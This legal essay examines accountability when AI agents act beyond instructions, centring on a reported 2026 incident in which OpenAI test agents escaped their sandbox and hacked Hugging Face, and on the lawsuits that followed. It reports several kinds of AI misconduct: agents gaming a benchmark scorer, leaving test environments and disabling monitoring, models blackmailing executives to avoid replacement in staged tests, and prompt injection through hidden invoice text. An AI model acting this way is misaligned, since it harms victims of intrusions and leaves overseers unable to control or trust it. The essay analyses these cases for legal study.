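# Accountability and Fundamental Rights When AI Systems Act Without Human Control

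## What does it mean for an AI system to act without human control, and why is that a problem for the law?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes steps toward it using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork, and nobody checks every step because that would cancel most of the saving. Occasionally an agent does something serious that no person ordered. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI had broken into the platform Hugging Face "without direct human instruction", in the words of Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. Legal systems developed around acts that people choose, alone or through the organisations they run. When nobody chose an act, courts have to look for a person to connect it to, and the people it hurt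 are unsure whom to turn to.

### What an agent is, and how much control people keep

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and notes that even leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI stresses the independent completion of a task, while Anthropic stresses the model's direction of its own processes and tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 widely used products, offers working tests that are more useful for legal purposes. To be included, a product had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user, break a broad objective into steps (using tools at least three times on its own), handle vague instructions, and change things in the outside world. The last ability matters most to a lawyer because an agent can directly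 cause harm, for example by hacking a website, whereas a chatbot's bad output usually does harm when a person acts on it.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, compares hotels, buys the flights and downloads the boarding passes. The person asked for the holiday but did not choose the website, the room or the cancellation terms.

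Control comes in degrees. Some products stop for approval before making a payment or changing a file. Others, such as Perplexity's Comet browser, gave users no easy way to steer the agent once it had started, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop mechanism for four of their 30 products. "Loss of control" is more serious and means that the people responsible for a system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. The legal problem starts well before that point, because a company that shuts its agent down after an hour must still explain what the agent did during that hour.

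### Acting beyond instructions

An agent acts beyond instructions when it does something that the people running it neither asked for nor permitted. This can happen in three ways. They can look alike from outside, but different people could have prevented each one.

An agent uses **forbidden means** when it pursues its assigned goal in a way its instructions rule out. Suppose a wholesaler tells an agent to find out when a late shipment will arrive, using only the carrier's public tracking page. The page is down, so the agent finds a carrier employee's password in an old email, logs into the carrier's internal system and reports the arrival time. Engineers use the term "reward hacking" for a closely related problem, in which a system optimises for an outcome in a way its developers did not intend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists half a dozen overlapping names for this family of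 problems.

Often nobody has explicitly forbidden what an AI system does, because instructions rarely list everything a sensible employee would avoid. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. One agent, in a dispute over keeping something confidential, had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

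**A goal acquired in training.** The agent pursues a goal other than the one it was assigned. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to sort appointment requests. During training, the developer happened to reward the system for gathering more information, so it tends to do this whether or not the task requires it. At night it opens patients' full medical files and copies them to its own storage.

The evidence for this kind of failure is more theoretical. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several works arguing that reward-based training could produce unintended goals, including a drive toward self-preservation, but such arguments are weaker evidence than observed cases. The Law Commission describes a test by an AI developer (Anthropic) in which 16 models handled email for fictitious companies and then learned that they faced replacement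 or that the company's objectives had changed. Some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets, even when expressly ordered not to. The results are suggestive, but the scenarios were staged and the behaviour is hard to classify. A model that resorts to blackmail to avoid replacement may have acquired a goal of staying in operation, or may be using forbidden means to protect the job it was given. A court would face the same ambiguity in a real incident.

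**Diversion by an outsider.** Text from strangers can redirect an agent that reads it. Suppose a housing association's agent reads and pays repair invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice containing, in white type on a white background, an instruction for any AI system reading it to email the tenants' bank details to a certain address, and the agent does so. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In 2025 they showed that malicious text on a web page could act as a command to Comet. The attacks do not always work. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested obeyed strangers in some cases and resisted an injected message in another.

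English lawyers already attach consequences to some of these differences. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, issued a non-binding legal statement on harm from AI. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. When a wrongdoer misuses an AI system, the companies that built and deployed it will probably not be liable unless the system was plainly dangerous. When the system causes harm by acting autonomously, they probably will be, unless nobody could have foreseen the harm. On that reading, the housing association's suppliers are less likely to be liable than the clinic's. The distinction looks less clear in practice, though, because anyone who connects an agent to strangers' emails knows that strangers can write whatever they like in them.

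### The people around the system

The clinic example shows who is typically involved, and how unevenly control and knowledge fall among them.

| Who | In the example | What they usually control | What they usually know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained and built the system | Training, built-in limits, updates | Its own test results and earlier incidents; little about this clinic |
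| Deployer | The clinic | Which files and tools the agent can reach, and which steps need approval | Its patients and its computers; little about the model's workings |
| User | The receptionist who gives the agent its task | The request, and sometimes a stop button | The task; often not how far the agent's access extends |
| Outside tester | A firm that probes the system before release | The test environment and its connections to the internet | What happened under test conditions |
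| Victim | The patient | Almost nothing | Perhaps that something happened; often not that an AI did it |

The "operator" is whoever is running the system when it acts. Here that is the clinic, but a developer running its own experiment is also an operator. One company can occupy several rows of the table, and several companies can share one row. The Law Commission counts seven stages between collecting training data and monitoring a finished system, each potentially handled by a different firm in a different country. In its example of a diagnostic system, the healthcare provider can switch the system off but had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the data shaped the design but has no contact with patients. Staufer and colleagues reach a similar result for business software, where the platform cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent and the customers cannot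 inspect the underlying model.

Companies also publish little that would fill the gaps. Staufer and colleagues found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the index. Victims are in the worst position, because the same survey found no documented practice of telling people that they were dealing with an AI for 21 of the 30, and six explicitly made their web traffic resemble an ordinary person's browser. Lawyers and philosophers speak of "many hands" when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can easily show whose contribution caused it.

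One response is to place liability on whoever has control. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a European policy brief, argues that liability should move from users to developers as agents need less from their users, much as British legislation on self-driving cars moves it from the occupant to the manufacturer. The Taskforce's statement, which describes existing law and proposes no reform, takes a similar view. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, according to the statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

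### Responsibility, liability and accountability

The differences between these words are worth keeping, though writers on AI often use them interchangeably. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, say that by "responsibility" they mean human and institutional accountability.

*Responsibility* is the broadest of the three terms. A person is responsible for an outcome if others can fairly trace it to what she did or failed to do, whether or not any law applies. *Liability* is a legal position in which a court can order a person to pay compensation or, in criminal law, punish her. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, such as a regulator, and to accept the consequences if the explanation fails.

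Responsibility, liability and accountability can fall on different people. If the clinic's IT manager saw three warnings about the agent's access and ignored them, she is responsible in the everyday sense. But the clinic may be liable to the patients, and its directors may have to account for the episode to the data-protection regulator. In banking, Hong Kong's monetary authority tells boards and senior managers that they "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". An article in Solicitors Journal cautions that such a duty may inform the question of who pays a customer's losses without settling it.

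### Why the law needs a person

No current AI system is a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and owe duties in law. Nobody can therefore sue or prosecute the agent itself, which owes no duty of care and has no assets to pay with. Human beings and companies are legal persons, and legislatures and courts can recognise others. The Law Commission mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Whether AI systems should also be recognised is a separate debate, tied to the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

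Courts therefore rely on attribution, which means treating an act as the act of a particular person, company or state. Attribution alone rarely decides a case, because most legal tests also depend on what the person intended, knew or should have foreseen. The wholesaler's manager did not intend a break-in, since she had told the agent to use the public page, and she learned of it only afterwards. But perhaps she should have foreseen it if she had given the agent years of old emails to search.

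The Singapore Court of Appeal faced an early version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Solicitors Journal recounts. Trading programs had made contracts at about 250 times the market price, without anyone being involved in the individual trades. The legal argument over mistake depended on somebody's state of mind, and the majority looked to the programmer's when he wrote the program. That solution suits deterministic software, which follows rules its programmer wrote. But nobody wrote a rule that the wholesaler's agent should use a stranger's password, so a court examining the programmer's state of mind would find nothing about that act.

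Requiring proof of knowledge causes a similar problem in criminal law. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised, learns that false statements increase sales, and starts making them. English law punishes making such statements knowingly or recklessly. The employees never read the letters, so they did not know the statements were false. They were reckless only if they were aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. If they were not reckless either, nobody has committed this crime, even though the false statements caused investors to lose money.

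Foreseeability is easier for victims to establish, since a claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact chain of events. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a household robot injures a baby after a huge number of safe tests. Some injury of that general kind was foreseeable once a machine was moving around a home with an infant in it. Even so, a maker that took every reasonable precaution may have breached no duty, and the family may recover nothing in negligence, the branch of law that compensates for carelessness. The Law Commission also points out that much of the harm humans cause each other goes uncompensated, so a gap in liability calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes of imposing liability.

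### Fundamental rights

Compensation is only part of what a victim may want. Fundamental rights are those that constitutions and treaties guarantee, such as life, privacy, property and an effective remedy, which means a real chance to have a breach established, stopped and made good. They mainly bind states. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, member states promise to secure the rights, and people can bring complaints to the court in Strasbourg only against a state, not a company. The United States Constitution also mainly restrains government. A patient whose files the clinic's agent has copied therefore cannot simply take the developer to a human-rights court. If the clinic is a public hospital, she can complain about the state's own conduct. If it is private, she must argue that the state failed to protect her by leaving her without adequate laws, supervision or remedies.

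A breach of a right also differs from a harm that a court will compensate. When an agent books the holiday for the wrong week, the user loses money, which she may recover under contract law, but no fundamental right is at stake. When strangers' software goes through the patient's medical history, a fundamental right is at stake, but she may be unable to show any financial loss. Interface observes that tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongs outside contract, typically requires material damage, while much of the harm from AI agents may be immaterial, including violations of fundamental rights. Some statutes do compensate immaterial harm, but the patient may care more about learning what the agent copied, having it deleted and making sure it cannot happen again.

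The night at the clinic raises the questions of who is accountable for what the agent did, and what they and the state owe the people whose files it opened. A good answer to one question can leave the other unanswered.

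## What happened at Hugging Face, and who is being held to account for it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The incident has become the main test case for who is accountable when an AI system acts beyond its instructions, because both companies published unusually detailed accounts of it and the State of California has sued. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

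### The intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym that asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models took part, but an unreleased internal research model drove most of what followed. The models ran with reduced safeguards, which makes some sense because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But this left the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everybody outside.

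That isolation had already failed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the intrusion first emerged in May. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) recounts a chronology set out by a nonprofit that later sued OpenAI. The nonprofit, drawing largely on OpenAI's own report, alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May. It also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised piece of internal software offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later.

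OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to study what the agents did next. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack. According to Greenblatt's short summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, although each had a separate environment. About 700 of them joined the attack.

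Hugging Face reconstructed the attack itself, recovering some 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with about two and a half days of activity inside its systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In under 13 hours, the agents went from a foothold on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of the company's computers. Hugging Face found that they had opened only five customer datasets, whose names and files all suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test. It reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

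Accounts of what the agents were after differ slightly. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents inferred that the platform might hold solutions to the test and went looking for them. One investigator, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Greenblatt's summary, within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats. Wijk and colleagues therefore think the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. On either account the agents wanted a good score, so they seem to have used forbidden means to get it rather than pursued a separate goal acquired in training.

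### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and told the public on 16 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) uses a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August to describe how the company learned of its own part. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and discovered that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, eight days after the last recorded action.

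OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, all of which OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report of 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This may matter a good deal in court, because it suggests that the technology to catch the agents existed and OpenAI had not applied it to these tests.

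A court or a reader can probably rely on what OpenAI admits in these reports, since companies have little reason to invent facts that hurt them. Omissions are harder to judge. The outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), while the web version of Wijk and colleagues' report gives a scope beginning on 26 June. Neither period includes May, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about the early warnings. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would not choose to publish.

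### The first legal responses

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it has not sued. It worked with OpenAI on the response, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, presented the incident as an argument for openness and collaboration in AI safety. Its reported losses also seem modest for an intrusion on this scale. A victim is entitled to let a matter drop, but when the only one with a straightforward claim does so, private law gives others little leverage over the company responsible. Public officials and, more unusually, a nonprofit have tried to hold the company to account instead.

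On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general, who enforce state law, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run such tests responsibly. They relied on press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that one agent had left notes on escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. They also wrote that agents had used logins found online to enter four other services. Their demand to stop had no legal force of its own, but the letter put OpenAI on notice, and a company that destroys evidence after such a letter risks court sanctions.

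Alabama went further by issuing a subpoena, a compulsory demand for documents, on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state is examining whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer-protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Florida's Attorney General had already sued OpenAI in June, before the intrusion, and sought to hold Altman personally liable, partly on the ground that the company's practices were a public nuisance. On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary order blocking OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

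The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The inquiry covers the whole industry and may not produce a finding about Hugging Face.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids accessing a computer system, or causing someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". It also alleges that OpenAI took data without permission and introduced harmful code. Section 502 lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST owns none of the computers involved, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows a plaintiff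 to challenge a business practice that breaks another law if the plaintiff lost money or property because of the practice.

LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, which may be enough to let it sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law when it spends staff time countering a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the time did not go into preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could answer that explaining AI incidents to regulators is LASST's ordinary work.

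The word "knowingly" is the harder problem for LASST. OpenAI knew that it was running hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that it also knew that its agents were out of its control. But OpenAI seems to have learned about Hugging Face only afterwards. LASST will have to persuade a judge that it is enough for OpenAI to have known that agents sometimes escape, even if it didn't know that they were inside a particular company's computers.

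LASST cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, to counter the argument that the agents did the hacking. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* quotes a statement from LASST that AI developers cannot escape the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it". The section helps LASST less than the statement suggests, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and a plaintiff must still prove knowledge where the law requires it.

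LASST has asked for an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through AI agents. It is not seeking compensation. The order would do little to prevent a repeat of the July incident, when OpenAI did not know where its agents were. The changes LASST wants to OpenAI's development practices, reported in ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), would probably matter more. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit".

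### California's complaint

In 2025, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in return for a binding agreement on security, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. He opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena that autumn. On 16 November he filed a 31-page complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint leaves room to add up to 100 more defendants.

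The first claim uses the same Unfair Competition Law as LASST's suit, but the Attorney General does not have to show that his office lost anything. The law covers business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent", and any one of the three is enough.

- **Unlawful** practices break some other law. California alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. Where the other law requires knowledge, the state faces the same difficulty as LASST.
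- **Unfair** practices can break the Unfair Competition Law even if no other statute forbids them. Courts have used several tests, and one common approach weighs the harm that a practice causes against its usefulness. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- **Fraudulent** practices are those likely to mislead the public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. He contrasts them with models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them.

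The fraud allegation may be the easiest for the state to prove, because the main evidence is OpenAI's public statements and its own later reports. A judge could find that the company misled people about its testing without having to resolve difficult questions about AI.

The second claim is public nuisance. A nuisance unreasonably interferes with other people's health, safety or use of property, and it is public when it affects a community or a considerable number of people. A factory that lets fumes drift over a town is a typical example. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe development and testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to potential harm, and that this harm outweighs the social value of testing in that way.

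Courts have applied public nuisance law to much more than fumes. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint was in a great many houses, whereas the July intrusion mainly affected one company. California therefore has to argue that exposing everyone on the internet to a risk itself interferes with the public's rights. Courts elsewhere have been wary of extending nuisance law in such ways. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a large award against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law did not cover the marketing of medicines. I expect OpenAI to attack the nuisance claim first.

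### Why the agents' intentions are beside the point

LASST's complaint, citing the METR investigation, quotes written reasoning in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Those words would be strong evidence of intent if a human employee had written them. California's two claims against OpenAI do not depend on what such text reveals about the agents.

Both claims concern the company's conduct. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court asks whether the business engaged in an unlawful, unfair or misleading practice, which it can do without meaning to hurt anyone. The practice here is how OpenAI ran and described its tests. In nuisance, a court asks whether the defendant created or helped to create an unreasonable danger to the public. The agents are part of that danger, like the fumes in the factory case, and the state does not have to prove any intent on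 their part. It also does not have to show that OpenAI is vicariously liable for the agents, as an employer is for its staff.

What OpenAI knew can still matter. The paint companies lost partly because they had known about the danger, and Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI had itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has described what happened in July as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The two descriptions are compatible, because an action can be foreseeable even if no human directed it.

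### What "more than 80 incidents" means

Bonta counts the intrusion as one of 80 incidents that are known about. The complaint attributes the figure to OpenAI, which it says informed his office of more than 80 occasions when agents escaped the company's control in tests. These are the company's own reports, and they do not amount to 80 confirmed attacks. The incidents that the complaint describes range from agents using the internet during a test to the entry into Australian government websites in June.

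The allegation about disclosure may be more damaging than the total number of incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents by the time California sued. If the figures are right and comparable, that is roughly a third of the total. The state also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the others, so it is unclear how many were serious.

### What California could win, and OpenAI's answer

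The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. Bonta also wants to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return any money or property it gained through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation the state proves.

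The size of that penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them if each of 80 incidents were one violation, which would be trivial for OpenAI, but $88 million if each of the 17,600 recorded actions counted. Penalties for misleading statements could be even larger. In a 2022 case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties after the trial judge counted misleading communications one by one.

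An order about future conduct probably matters more to the state, and to get one it will want to show that the danger continues. It cites an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent in a training run allegedly left its environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

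OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had recognised. He said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions, and that it would continue to work with the Attorney General. Other developers have also disclosed incidents, and there is a real risk that suing the company that published the most about its failures will discourage its competitors from disclosing theirs.

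The reply has a weakness as a legal defence, however, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The comparison with other laboratories would help more if OpenAI could show that its precautions matched or exceeded theirs, since that would bear on whether its testing was unreasonable. The comparison might also persuade a judge that industry-wide rules would work better than an order against one company.

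### What Anthropic told investors

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which has had incidents of its own, has acknowledged how unsettled the law is. Companies that plan to sell shares to the public in the United States must tell investors about their risks, and these take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page registration document, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that its models might gain access to other organisations' systems against a user's wishes, and that people could sue it over harm the models cause.

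The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists some of the questions Anthropic considers unsettled, including whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it. Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in their risk disclosures because shareholders may sue if one is left out. Such disclosures are therefore poor evidence that a risk is likely, but reasonable evidence that Anthropic's lawyers could not find a settled answer.

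The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sounded more confident, rejecting the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, but wondered whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw. The July incident does not easily fit his description, since OpenAI was both developer and user and had instructed its agents to do something else.

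Anthropic also told investors that the limits on liability in its contracts might not hold up against claims over autonomous agents. Those limits bind customers who agreed to them. A third party in Hugging Face's position, with no such contract, would have to rely on the general law.

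## Is a company answerable for its AI as it is for an employee?

Companies regularly pay for their employees' wrongs, including ones they forbade. If a delivery driver ignores his employer's speed limit and carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the employer, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver with great care. Courts cannot apply this rule, called vicarious liability, to an AI system today, because it depends on a wrong committed by another legal person. It still seems a natural model for AI agents, which also do a company's work and sometimes break its rules. In contract law, it has been much easier to treat what a machine does as a company's own act.

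### How vicarious liability works

The leading English statement of the test for vicarious liability comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), in which a woman sued a religious organisation because one of its elders had raped her. A claimant must prove three things.

Someone other than the employer must have committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or assault. The employer need not have done anything wrong or owed the victim any duty.

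The wrongdoer must also have been an employee, or in a relationship "akin to employment". Judges look at whether the work was paid, how integral it was to the organisation, who controlled and benefited from it, how people were appointed and removed, and whether there was a hierarchy. No single feature is essential. The court in *BXB* found the elder's position akin to employment even though he was unpaid. In an earlier case, the prison service was liable for a prisoner working in a prison kitchen who dropped a sack of rice on a woman. But the rule does not cover independent contractors. Barclays was not liable for a doctor accused of assaulting job applicants during medical examinations, because he ran his own practice and the bank was only one of his clients.

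Finally, the wrong must be so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of the job. The claim in *BXB* failed on this test because the elder was at home and not doing any religious work when he attacked her. But prohibiting an act does not by itself free the employer from liability for it. Lord Nicholls said in a 2002 case that businesses should expect their agents to defy instructions sometimes. He thought it fairer for the business to bear the loss than for the victim to have only a claim against an individual who may have no money.

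### Where an AI system fails

An AI agent meets much of the test for an employment-like relationship. For example, an agent that sorts a clinic's appointment requests does work that is integral to the clinic and for its benefit. The clinic has at least some control over the agent and can stop using it at any time. But the courts developed the test to compare one kind of human worker with another, and no senior English court has extended it to software.

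The requirement that the agent commit a tort is a bigger obstacle. Only legal persons owe duties in tort, so when the wholesaler's AI agent logs into the carrier's system with someone else's password, it commits no tort for which the wholesaler could be vicariously liable. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the same point about American law. Weil writes that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained him, but the same break-in by an AI agent does not make the company liable.

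A victim can still hold a company vicariously liable for the employees who work with the system. If an engineer at a clinic carelessly gave the agent access to every patient's file, the clinic is liable for the engineer's carelessness. But the patient has to prove that the engineer was careless. If the clinic were vicariously liable for the agent itself, it would be liable even if no person had been careless.

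The reason for the rule seems to apply equally well to AI. In *BXB* the court said the core idea is that an organisation which benefits from someone's activities should bear the cost of wrongs that person commits in the course of them. A company that replaces ten clerks with an agent keeps the benefit but, at least under this doctrine, no longer bears the cost. English judges cannot, however, substitute this reasoning for the legal tests. They may use it as a final check in difficult cases, which might occasionally help a claimant, but treating software as capable of committing a tort would be a much larger change, and probably one for Parliament to make.

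### What if the law did treat an AI system like an employee?

Weil thinks that if the law changed so that AI systems owed duties in tort, a company would probably be liable when its system used wrongful means to complete an assigned task. The company would probably not be liable when the system pursued an unintended goal acquired in training. He compares this to a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival.

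The UK Supreme Court case *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) tests that distinction well because an employee was given access to data for a legitimate task and used it for a purpose of his own. Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a verbal warning he had received for minor misconduct. In November 2013 the company gave him payroll data on about 126,000 staff to pass to its external auditors. He did so but secretly kept a copy, and two months later he put the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. He had set up a false email account to frame one of them. More than 9,000 current and former staff sued Morrisons.

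The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both held Morrisons vicariously liable. They reasoned that handling and disclosing the data was close to what the company had asked Skelton to do, and that the events from his receiving the data to his publishing it formed an unbroken chain. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Morrisons was not liable merely because Skelton's job gave him the opportunity to leak the data, and that it was "highly material" whether he was acting on his employer's business or for personal reasons.

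| What the employee did | Why | Was the employer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| A petrol station attendant beat a customer while ordering him never to return (*Mohamud*, 2016) | He was purporting to act on his employer's business | Yes |
| A managing director assaulted an employee who challenged one of his decisions (*Bellman*, 2018) | He was asserting his authority as a manager | Yes |
| A police officer left his post and opened fire in a bar where his partner worked (*Hartwell*, 2004) | Jealousy | No |
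| An auditor published his colleagues' payroll data (*Morrison*, 2020) | A grudge against the employer | No |

The wholesaler's agent resembles the attendant because it broke into the carrier's system to find out when the shipment would arrive, which the wholesaler wanted to know. Likewise, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had set them, and Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable if tort law applied to AI systems. The housing association would probably answer for its agent too, since an employee who falls for a fraudulent invoice is still trying to do her job.

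The case of the clinic's agent is harder. Like Skelton, it had access to confidential files for one purpose and used them for another, and under *Morrison* access alone does not make an employer liable. But the judgment distinguishes employees who serve their employer's business "however misguidedly" from those who pursue solely their own interests. A patient could argue that an agent which collects far too much information is doing its job badly, and that it has no grudge or private life to explain its behaviour. Weil's prediction seems sounder for a system that had plainly abandoned its work, such as by copying itself to an outside server to avoid being replaced.

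So even if Parliament or a court removed the current obstacles, this route would become weaker the further a system departed from its task. Someone harmed by an agent that took shortcuts could recover damages, but someone harmed by an agent that had stopped doing its job might get nothing, even though the second failure is probably more dangerous. In *Morrison* there was at least a human wrongdoer, Skelton, who was sentenced to eight years in prison and whom his colleagues could in theory have sued. In the clinic's case, there is no equivalent person to punish or sue.

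The distinction would also give a developer an odd incentive to argue in its defense that its own model had developed an agenda. The developer would hold most of the evidence on that question, and the evidence might well be ambiguous, as it was for the models that blackmailed fictional executives in Anthropic's tests.

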